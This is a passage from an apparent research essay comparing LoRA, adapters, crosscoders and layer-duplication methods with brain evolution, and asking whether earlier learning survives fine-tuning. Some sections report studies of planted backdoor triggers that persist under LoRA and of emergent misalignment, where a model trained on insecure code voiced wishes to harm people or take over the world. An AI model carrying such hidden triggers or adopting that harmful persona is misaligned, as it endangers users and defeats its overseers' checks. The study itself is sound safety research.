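$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^{\top}.$$

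At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. They measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on text like that used in pretraining. Some of their results were:

| Model, task and LoRA rank | Intruder strength kept (λ) | Change in accuracy on the new task | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, spotting duplicate questions, 8 | 0.7 | none | 33.2% |
| LLaMA2, math, 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | 25.2% |
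| LLaMA2, math, 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2, code, 64 | 0.7 | +0.3% | 4.3% |

Moderately shrinking the intruders usually recovered some of the old ability with little loss of the new one. When the team instead shrank an original singular vector of similar strength in RoBERTa, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting, though how much varied. In the code models, halving the intruders reduced forgetting by 24.4% at rank 16 but by only 8.3% at rank 64. The original weights were all still there, so the lost performance must have come from interference by the adapter. The large drop in new-task performance in the third row shows that some models rely on their intruders for the new task.

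*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) followed this up by calculating how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Updates of the same size caused up to 240 times as much forgetting in layers predicted to be above the threshold as in layers below it. Limiting the strength of the update in each layer reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the new task.

Intruders can also build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one for the next. Each task added more intruders. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at low ranks, where intruders were most common. Of these results, this one looks most like the layering argument's picture, in which later additions interfere with earlier ones. But the team measured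 skills rather than drives, and the problem arose because they merged the adapters. If they had kept one adapter per task and used it alone, as Houlsby and colleagues did, later tasks couldn't have affected earlier ones.

### Does LoRA learn less and forget less?

After a single round of training, LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The best-known evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model, on code or math and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. To measure how well the model kept its old abilities, they averaged its scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

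Some of their models trained on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages, much as in pretraining. The best results for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256 were:

| Training material | Method | Score on new skill | Score on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Code | LoRA | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Math | Full fine-tuning | 29.3% | 61.3% |
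| Math | LoRA | 20.3% | 61.6% |

The scores for code fit the paper's title. LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to reach about the level that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion, but it preserved more of the old abilities. Math is an exception, because full fine-tuning learned far more than LoRA and forgot hardly any more. Biderman and colleagues note that the math pages were mostly ordinary English sentences, which may be why neither method caused much forgetting.

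Other models were trained on much smaller sets of questions and answers. On code, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%, while rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%. Scores on old abilities were 41.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.9% after training at rank 64. So the rank is a rough control, with higher ranks allowing both more learning and more forgetting. Full fine-tuning made changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters, which may explain why small adapters fell behind.

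We would expect a model that learns less to forget less, so these comparisons don't settle whether LoRA itself protects old abilities. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models with nearly equal accuracy on the new task and still found less forgetting with LoRA. But the advantage depended on the settings, and at high learning rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

Old behavior that survives under an adapter can be undesirable. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden behaviors that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Later full fine-tuning on an ordinary task may overwrite the link between the trigger and the behavior, while LoRA often leaves it intact. The paper argues that low rank alone doesn't explain this difference well. A backdoor is much simpler than a drive, but the result supports the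 idea that training an adapter can leave an unwanted habit in place beneath new skills.

### Reinforcement learning with very small adapters

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA can match full fine-tuning much more often than earlier results suggested. Researchers led by John Schulman tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate for each. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. To match full fine-tuning, adapters also had to cover all the layers, especially those that hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had put adapters only on the attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens.

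In supervised training, high-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. In RL on math problems, even rank-1 adapters seemed to match full fine-tuning, though the scores were noisy.

Thinking Machines had expected this from a calculation about information. In the type of RL they used, each answer receives one score at the end, which carries roughly one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. One of their runs had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the scores supplied at most

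$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times that number. In supervised training, each token typically carries up to about one bit of information. By that estimate, the 73 million tokens of code questions and answers that Biderman and colleagues used could contain more than 200 times as much information as the scores in the RL run.

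The success of rank 1 also agrees with the earlier finding that a single direction in each matrix accounts for most of RL's improvement in reasoning. It suggests RL needs to add very little to a network to teach it a skill like reasoning. Although the calculation limits how much the scores can specify, behavior could still change a lot. If a base model can already imitate many characters, a few bits could be enough to select a different one. Thinking Machines tested mathematical ability and didn't look for changes in goals.

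### An adapter made from old weights

Some variants of LoRA blur the boundary between old and new weights from the start. PiSSA, for example, takes the strongest directions out of the pretrained matrix, uses them as the starting values of A and B, and freezes what remains. Training then changes the most influential parts of the old matrix, so PiSSA edits existing weights even though it has the form of an adapter.

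Zhu and colleagues predicted that PiSSA would suit RL badly, because they had found that RL tends to avoid those dominant directions. They compared it with ordinary LoRA on math problems, using two small models. PiSSA gave no clear benefit, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed early, while LoRA was more stable. The Thinking Machines article only lists the performance of PiSSA and similar variants as an open question, but Zhu and colleagues say Thinking Machines expected PiSSA to bring further gains, and they present their results as evidence against that view.

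The lack of a benefit is weak support for their explanation. He et al. tested 20 LoRA variants in more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks, and found that ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of them once its settings, especially the learning rate, were right. So it is not unusual for a variant to fail to improve on LoRA in RL. The collapses are better evidence because they fit the specific prediction that forcing RL to change dominant directions does harm.

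These results also leave open whether LoRA creates intruders during RL. Shuttleworth and colleagues examined only models that had gone through supervised training. If RL needs only small changes away from the dominant directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue, an adapter might make them without adding a strong new direction.

### Comparison with a duplicated brain nucleus

The extra cerebellar nuclei of mammals are separate parts in a stronger sense than any of these adapters. Each nucleus has its own cells, which send fibers to their own, slightly shifted targets. A LoRA adapter has no targets of its own, because its output is added to the old matrix's output before the next layer. A bottleneck adapter is a little more separate, because the old matrices can't absorb its nonlinear step, but it too works on signals that the rest of the network shares.

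A duplicated brain nucleus probably started with a working set of cell types and then diverged, whereas an adapter normally starts with no effect and learns a correction to the network around it. However, developers can recover the original network exactly by switching off an unmerged adapter. Removing the newer nuclei would not restore the ancestral brain, because the original nucleus also kept evolving after the duplication.

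## Does earlier learning survive underneath later training?

Much of what a network learns in pretraining survives later training, even when its behavior changes a lot. Fine-tuned models reuse many of the base model's internal features, and training that seems to remove an ability often only hides it. It is much harder to show that training has deleted an ability completely.

### Deletion, suppression and reuse

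Suppose that developers fine-tune a model that writes English and Portuguese until it answers only in English. Training could have affected its Portuguese in several ways:

| Outcome | What happened to the Portuguese | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The weights no longer hold it | Relearning takes as much training as it would for a similar network that never knew Portuguese |
| Suppression | The weights still hold it, but something keeps it out of the answers | It returns after a small change, such as brief training or an unusual prompt |
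| Reuse | Parts that once served Portuguese now serve the English answers | The same internal features are active in both, and altering them changes the English |

A model that never answers in Portuguese could fit any of these outcomes, so how quickly it relearns the language is better evidence than the missing behavior alone. If a similar network that never learned Portuguese needs 10,000 training steps to reach a certain level and the fine-tuned model needs only 50, most of the ability was still there. If it needs 4,000, part of the ability had probably gone. Deletion is the hardest outcome to establish, because someone may later find another way to bring the ability back. The outcomes can also occur together, as when training suppresses an old habit and reuses some of its machinery.

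### Reflexes that return after brain damage

The classic medical account of suppression comes from the nineteenth-century British neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. As Wiest explains in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (2012), Jackson applied the philosopher Herbert Spencer's ideas about evolution to patients with brain damage. He concluded that higher centers in the nervous system inhibit lower ones, which evolved earlier. When a higher center is damaged, the patient loses its function, and the lower center starts producing behavior. Jackson thought this behavior was less organized and less specific than what the patient had lost, according to *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson*.

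One good example is the grasp reflex, in which a young baby's fingers close around a finger pressed into the palm and cling to it. Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki (2012) report in *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* that all healthy infants do this in their first three months, and that the reflex usually disappears by six months as babies begin to use their hands voluntarily. Its circuit is in the spinal cord. Babies born without cerebral hemispheres still have the reflex, and in one adult patient the response took only 40 milliseconds, too little time for a signal to travel through the cortex and back.

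The spinal circuit for the grasp reflex remains after the reflex disappears. In one group of adults with frontal lobe damage, the reflex was present in 21 of 32 patients whose damage was near the midline and in 8 of 30 whose damage was farther to the side. Futagi and colleagues conclude that the maturing brain inhibits the reflex without removing it. They think frontal areas gradually take control of the spinal circuit, so that flexible, voluntary grasping replaces automatic grasping. If so, the brain both suppresses and reuses the old circuit.

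The return of these reflexes isn't always a sign of damage, though. *Evaluating Primitive Reflexes in Early Childhood as a Potential Biomarker* cites studies in which the palmomental reflex, a twitch of the chin when someone strokes the palm, appeared in 6% to 27% of adults aged 20 to 50 and in 28% to 60% of people over 60. These reflexes also don't support MacLean's triune brain model. They show that one circuit can inhibit another in an adult, but not that evolution left the inhibited circuit unchanged or added the other on top of it.

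Frontal damage can also release learned behavior. In a condition called utilization behavior, patients pick up and use whatever objects an examiner presents, even after the examiner asks them to stop. In one explanation Wiest describes, seeing an object triggers a well-practiced sequence of actions, which a supervisory system in the frontal lobes normally suppresses. Utilization behavior is a closer parallel to fine-tuning than a reflex is, because the patients learned those actions earlier in their lives, as a model learns its first behaviors in pretraining.

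### Old features in fine-tuned models

Researchers can look for reuse more directly in a neural network than in a brain, because they can record and alter everything the network calculates. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a network's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text) into features, many of which respond to one recognizable kind of content.

Marks and colleagues survey several such findings. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the fine-tuned version too, which suggests that many features keep their meaning. Some features are active on pretraining text in which people flatter, keep secrets or speak sarcastically. When researchers strengthened these features in a fine-tuned model, the assistant began to show the corresponding behavior. This meets both parts of the test for reuse, because the features are active on pretraining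 text and also control the assistant's behavior after fine-tuning.

Another team found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the assistant character from other characters. The base model already has this direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Shifting a fine-tuned model's activations away from the assistant end of this direction can make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant.

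Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. Features from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features that arise in later training, in which case researchers would mostly notice the reused ones. Experiments on whether fine-tuning adds new abilities have also had mixed results. Models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model already has. But small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired new abilities.

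### How many features are new?

Researchers can estimate how much fine-tuning adds by comparing a base model with its chat version using a crosscoder, a tool that builds one list of features for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the original crosscoder had labeled many features as new even though the base model already had them.

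A crosscoder approximates the activations of the two models, apart from a constant term, as

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here f is how active feature j is on a piece of text, and each d is the direction that represents the feature in one of the models. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

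The original training procedure penalizes each feature by

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

to keep the list economical. This causes two errors. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The penalty also allows the crosscoder to list one shared concept twice, as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, because the total cost is the same:

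$$f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert = f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, and found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

They then checked the 3,176 features that the original tool had labeled chat-only by comparing how strongly each feature's direction appeared in the base model's activations and in the chat model's. A base-to-chat ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the features failed this check. A revised crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features instead of penalizing their lengths, labeled fewer features chat-only but found more that passed. The original tool had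 overcounted new features and missed some real ones. Marks and colleagues put the share of chat-specific features in this work at under 1%.

Many of the remaining features concern the assistant's role. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test whether these features affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid and the full chat model, while the less specific half closed 6%. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't explain mattered at least as much as the part it could.

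The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text, so some of the features it classifies as chat-specific may be reused old ones too.

Crosscoders have nearly the opposite problem with narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), they favor common features over rare, weak ones, but the rare ones are often responsible for the change in behavior. The paper modifies the crosscoder to concentrate on differences between the two models. In tests on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights, strengthening or weakening a few of the features it found was enough to change the trained behavior, so a very small share of new features can have a large effect.

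### Abilities that training hides

Leaving out the usual chat formatting is a simple way to see that a fine-tuned model still contains its base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain line of text asking for a poem about cats. The model treated the line as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. The older behavior had survived later training, and the format of the prompt determined which behavior appeared.

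Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found a similar pattern in controlled experiments. Fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learned a small transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper, that made the abilities look different or absent. When they trained the model further on a task where a hidden ability was useful, the ability returned within a few steps. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training in this way while fine-tuning it for a seemingly unrelated task.

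*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a reason that later training is so easy to undo. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, so compression measures how well the model fits each set of training data. Disturbing the model, for example by training it further, changes its fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. The paper calls the resulting tendency to keep pretraining and lose alignment training "elasticity", and finds that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

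K2-Horizon had about 46 times as many tokens in pretraining as in SFT. If the effect were exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, the model's fit to the SFT examples would change about 46 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Real models may not follow this rule exactly, and the theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed that still needs testing.

Here the later learning is lost first, the reverse of catastrophic forgetting. This resembles Jackson's idea that disease reverses evolution by disabling the newest functions first. But the proposed cause is how much data each stage used, not which stage came first. Training with a small first stage and a large second one could separate the two explanations, because elasticity predicts that the older learning would then be easier to lose.

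The clearest evidence of suppression comes from research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular ability or body of knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an idealized version by training a model to imitate another model that had never been trained on the unwanted information. A few steps of further training could still undo the unlearning.

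They also used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". When a student with random initial weights learned from a teacher that had undergone unlearning, the student acquired the desired behavior but not the unwanted ability. Both networks had learned from outputs that didn't display the ability, but only the teacher had started with weights that contained it. The teacher's weights must therefore have kept something that didn't show in its outputs. An animal's brain similarly starts without what its parents learned.

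Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging a copy of the model with random noise and then training it to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This made the removal more durable, including on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The result suggests that removing old learning may require deliberately damaging the weights, even when training can change every weight.

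### Can full fine-tuning delete a behavior?

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* measured how often backdoors survive each kind of fine-tuning. The researchers planted them in three language models, so that a rare string of letters or a particular sentence made them give a label chosen by the attacker. At first the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary examples of three tasks, without the triggers, and measured how often the triggers still worked. The ranges cover all three models and both triggers:

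| Later task | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether movie reviews are positive | 9.4% to 77.6% | 87.1% to 100% |
| Judging whether customer reviews are positive | 20.3% to 99.6% | 84.2% to 100% |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 98.3% to 100% | 99.8% to 100% |

Full fine-tuning sometimes nearly eliminated the backdoor and sometimes hardly affected it. Fine-tuning on grammar failed completely to remove it. One possible reason is that the researchers had planted all the backdoors using reviews. Training on more reviews would adjust many of the same judgments, while training on grammar might not change them.

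Even the lowest figures don't prove that the backdoors were deleted, because the main experiments didn't measure how quickly the models could relearn the triggers. In the same paper, a modified form of LoRA reduced one trigger's success rate in BERT to 7.5% on movie reviews, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning. The original weights stayed frozen, so the backdoor was still there and would return if the adapter were removed. The method had strengthened the ordinary answer until it outweighed the one the trigger produced. A method that only suppresses a behavior can therefore do better on such a test than one that can delete it.

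Reports of catastrophic forgetting are ambiguous in the same way, because an ability that a model seems to have lost may return much faster than it first developed. Relearning tests would better indicate how much is permanently lost.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's character broadly. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterward, the model expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples never mentioned such things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

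Marks and colleagues explain the broad misalignment by noting that a malicious or careless character is more likely than a competent, honest assistant to write insecure code without telling the user. On their account, training on such code makes the assistant more like those characters in general. A further experiment with the same kind of code fits this explanation. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, writing it was no longer a sign of bad character, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

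A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found evidence of this mechanism. One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Misaligned behavior increased when the researchers turned the feature up and decreased when they turned it down. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning had apparently drawn on an existing representation of bad characters rather than creating a new one.

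The weight change behind this can be very compact. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the phenomenon is, a 2025 follow-up produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* similarly trains one such adapter on a 14-billion-weight model, using examples that give risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have 8,192 weights.

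But a change with few weights isn't necessarily weak. LoRA's multiplier, α/r, is 256 for this rank-1 adapter, compared with only 2 in the same paper's larger setup, which has rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The small adapter can change its matrix in only one direction, but that change can be large.

Emergent misalignment is poor evidence that each stage of training adds its own drive beside the old ones. Training on insecure code shifted many of the assistant's traits together, in a direction that pretraining had already made available, rather than just adding a tendency to write bad code. It does support a different worry, that a well-behaved model may still retain everything it needs to behave badly from earlier training.

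### Personas and layers

Marks and colleagues describe a "persona selection model" in which a trained model's behavior comes mostly from its assistant character, so the character's traits, beliefs and goals are the best guide to what the system will do. In the version they compare to an operating system, the network itself has no goals and only runs the character. They treat this version as one possibility among several and report an experiment that rules out its simplest form.

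The experiment used a prompt in which a user offers to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads would mean a probability exercise that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers, and tails would mean a seriously harmful request. The model had to continue the user's message rather than answer it, and it completed the sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the prompt, the base model predicted heads and tails about equally. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's predictions about events outside the assistant's own answers. The result doesn't show whether the network has acquired preferences of its own or the assistant's traits leak into other text the network produces.

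Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers a rival description with three layers:

- The surface layer consists of near-automatic responses to particular words or situations, such as stock cautious phrases on a sensitive subject.
- The character layer is a stable pattern of traits, which makes some responses much more likely than others, as a well-written character in a novel acts consistently.
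- The predictive ground layer is the underlying machinery that models text of every kind, including the user's side of the conversation. It has no values in the way that a character does.

Kulveit bases this mainly on long experience talking with models, especially Claude, and presents it as a rough sketch. He says the layers usually agree, but one can override another. For example, the character can replace a stock response with a more thoughtful one once the context is clear, and a very long prompt can establish a conversational pattern so strongly that prediction overrides the character.

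Both descriptions separate the character from the machinery that produces it, but they differ in how they explain behavior that doesn't fit the character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed in its reasoning that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that this was a flawed portrayal of a single character, about which the network had learned inconsistent things, namely that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple questions of this kind. On Kulveit's account, the "No" looks more like a surface reflex that a deeper layer then corrected. The example fits both accounts, but on Kulveit's a model could have lasting conflicts between parts that work differently.

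Kulveit's layers are a poor match for the training stages, although they may look similar, with prediction from pretraining at the bottom and later training on top. A functional layer is a part of the system with its own role in producing behavior, and training can create several in one stage or build one over many stages. The fine-tuning that shapes the character could also produce the surface responses. The character draws on people and fictional AIs in the pretraining data, which for newer base models also includes text about earlier chatbots, so part of the assistant exists before fine-tuning begins.

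## Which training regimes most resemble evolutionary accretion?

Methods that copy parts of a network, freeze the originals and train the copies come closest to the way evolution adds to brains. No leading chatbot is publicly known to have been made this way. The usual stages of training resemble evolution less, and some other methods search as evolution does but add no parts.

Six features of brain evolution can serve as criteria:

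- Old parts stay in place and keep working, though they may go on changing.
- The system gains new capacity, such as extra cells or weights.
- Some new parts begin as copies of old ones and then diverge.
- Variation is undirected, and selection acts on it afterward.
- Every intermediate has to work, because each animal must survive and reproduce.
- Each generation regrows the whole system from a compact recipe, the genome.

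| Regime | Old parts stay | New capacity | Copies diverge | Undirected variation, then selection | Every intermediate must work | Compact recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain evolution | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training from scratch on mixed data | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Full SFT | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| On-policy RL | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
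| LoRA, merged into the network | Partly | Until merged | No | No | No | No |
| Separate adapters | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New columns beside frozen ones | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Copied blocks beside frozen ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only at first | No |
| Robot model with a shielded backbone | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Evolution strategies | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
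| Evolutionary conditioning | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |

A "yes" for old parts means training can't change the old weights. Brain evolution is rated "partly" because old brain parts stay in use but keep evolving.

### Regimes that end with one set of weights

In training from scratch on mixed data, developers combine all their material and start from random weights, so no parts of an earlier network survive. But this is the only regime that comes close to the genome's compact recipe for a brain. If the code is the counterpart of the genome, as Byrnes suggests, then a fairly short program grows a whole new network each time. The match is only partial because the network is shaped mostly by its training data, which is far from compact. A model trained this way doesn't inherit its predecessor's accidental behaviors unless the data includes the predecessor's outputs.

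Full SFT starts from inherited weights. Much of the old network usually survives, but the method doesn't require that, and it adds no capacity.

On-policy RL tends to preserve more, and it has a faint likeness to variation and selection, because the model's answers vary partly at random. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula for a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer's score r with the average for a group of answers to the same problem:

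$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Good answers get a positive value and bad ones a negative value. If all the answers in a group fail, there is no difference to learn from. So the model has to stay good enough to succeed sometimes, which is a weak form of the rule that every intermediate must work. The random variation is in the answers, though, and the gradient still gives each weight a direction.

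Merging a LoRA adapter removes the boundary between old and new weights. In *Write small, learn forever*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) considered doing this almost continuously at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. The system would train a tiny rank-1 adapter while the model was in use, merge it and start another. The sum of many such updates could have a high rank, so the total change would look less and less like a single added part. The team also proposed storing recent updates so that it could undo them, which evolution can't do. They later questioned the whole approach, partly because merged models still forget and separate adapters are easier to swap.

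Separate adapters resemble accretion more when developers stack them than when they switch between them. If developers switch between adapters, the adapters never interact, so they are more like several species with a common ancestor than like parts of one brain. In stacking, developers train a second adapter while the first is active, so the second learns to correct signals that the first has already altered. Removing the first could then disrupt the second, much as removing an old brain region would disrupt newer ones that depend on it.

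### Adding columns and blocks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, built networks at Google DeepMind that gained a new part for every task. They trained one network, which they called a column, on a video game and froze it. For the next game they added a second column with random weights. In simplified form, each layer i of the new column calculated

$$h_i^{(2)} = f\!\left(W_i h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right),$$

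where the first term comes from the new column's own previous layer and the second from the old column's. No connections ran from new to old, so the new column couldn't disturb the old one.

The new column could still reuse some of the old column's features and not others. When the second game was a mirror image of Pong, the new column relied on the old column's visual layers and mostly relearned the layer above them. With a zoomed-in Pong, it reused only the simplest visual features. Across variants of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone, compared with 181% for full fine-tuning. Across a set of Atari games, the two methods were about equal, at 132% and 133%.

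Progressive networks grow by a column with each task, and Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used only a fraction of the added capacity. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column. An animal gets no such label, so its brain has to choose between approaching and fleeing on its own, as the lamprey's tectum does.

The new columns started out random. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) instead added copies of existing parts to a language model. A language model consists of a series of blocks, and each block adds its result to the signal it receives:

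$$y = x + F(x).$$

The researchers copied a block and set the last matrix in each of its two main parts to zero. This made F(x) zero, so the copy passed its input through unchanged. Its other matrices kept their old values, which could affect the output once training changed the zeroed matrices.

LLaMA Pro copied every fourth block of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, raising the total from 32 to 40. It then froze the original blocks and trained only the new ones, on 80 billion tokens of code and math. The score on a programming test rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 46.9% to 47.9%. Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, reached 33.5% on programming but only 31.1% on MMLU. But its further training used 500 billion tokens, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

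The old blocks stayed frozen only during the first stage, which resembled accretion. To turn the model into an assistant, the researchers then ran supervised fine-tuning on all 40 blocks, which could change the old blocks as well as the new ones.

### How a copied part starts out harmless

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, copy smaller parts, and their method is a closer match to gene duplication. It works on the MLP, a section of each block that processes one token at a time. The MLP multiplies its input X by a matrix W₁ to get a longer list of numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂:

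$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1), \qquad \text{output} = YW_2.$$

Each number in Y is the activity of one artificial neuron. The method has three steps:

1. Place a second copy of W₁ beside the first, so that every neuron has an identical twin.
2. Copy W₂ as well and halve both copies, so that the twins together contribute as much as the original neuron did.
3. Freeze the original half and train the new half.

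After the second step, the output is exactly what it was before:

$$\begin{bmatrix} Y & Y \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 W_2 \\ \tfrac12 W_2 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac12 YW_2 + \tfrac12 YW_2 = YW_2.$$

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12. Copying it and halving the outgoing weight gives two neurons, each with an activity of 3 and a weight of 2, that contribute 6 each. If the original is then frozen and training lowers the copy's activity to 1, the pair contributes 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 12. The frozen neuron still does its old calculation, but it supplies only half of the old output, so freezing it doesn't guarantee that the old ability survives.

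Adila and colleagues tested the method on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about 1 billion weights, using translation, two kinds of science questions and math problems. With its original weights frozen, the model learned most of the tasks about as well as a fully fine-tuned one and kept almost all of its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Growing only nine or ten layers was usually enough.

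With full fine-tuning, by comparison, the model's WinoGrande score fell to nearly zero after training on translation or on judging whether one statement follows from another. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so a model with no common sense could still get about half of them right by guessing. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form, and its common sense may have been suppressed rather than lost. The learning rate of 0.001, fifty times the rate that *LLaMA Pro* used for SFT, may also have made full fine-tuning more destructive than usual.

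The starting values of the new parts mattered as well. When Adila and colleagues added layers that started at zero and froze everything else, the model's old ability declined sharply as they added more layers. This is hard to reconcile with the results in *LLaMA Pro*, which also used zeros as starting values. The training data may explain the difference, since *LLaMA Pro* used a huge, varied collection of text and Adila and colleagues used narrow tasks.

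### Comparison with gene duplication

A duplicated gene also starts as a working copy. The halving has a rough parallel too, since duplicated genes in vertebrate brain cells often split an old role between them. But the genes did this by becoming active in different cell types, whereas the neurons each supply part of the strength of one output.

Duplicated genes and duplicated neurons diverge for different reasons. Mutations occur independently in each copy of a gene, so the copies drift apart even if nothing else distinguishes them. Gradient descent updates identical neurons in the same way, so they would remain identical. Freezing one copy lets the other diverge from it during training.

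Adila and colleagues also tried a second version, which trains both copies of W₁ and freezes the outgoing weights. The copies start out the same and receive the same corrections, so only some source of randomness, such as rounding, could make them differ. This version still did better on math than the first. Adila and colleagues attribute the improvement to letting the old weights change, which is probably right, so it isn't evidence that copying helps.

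Gene duplication is also accidental, and most duplicates disappear, whereas developers choose which parts of a network to copy and keep all the copies. *ADEPT* (2025), for example, measures how much each layer contributes to a model's general abilities and duplicates the layers that contribute least. Selection can act only after a gene has been duplicated, and may then remove the duplicate if it is harmful.

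### Keeping new parts from disturbing old ones

Some recent methods prevent interference completely. *SCALE* (2025) widens a network's layers but fixes the connections from new units to old ones at zero:

$$x'_{\text{old}} = W_{11}x_{\text{old}} + 0\cdot x_{\text{new}}, \qquad x'_{\text{new}} = W_{21}x_{\text{old}} + W_{22}x_{\text{new}}.$$

The new units can use the old ones but can't affect them, however long training lasts. Blocks inserted in the middle of a network, as in *LLaMA Pro*, begin to disturb the old function in the first steps of training. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) instead uses a gate that runs the added parts only when the input contains a new kind of data, such as audio, so the model's response to any other input stays exactly the same. Brains have no known equivalent of either guarantee.

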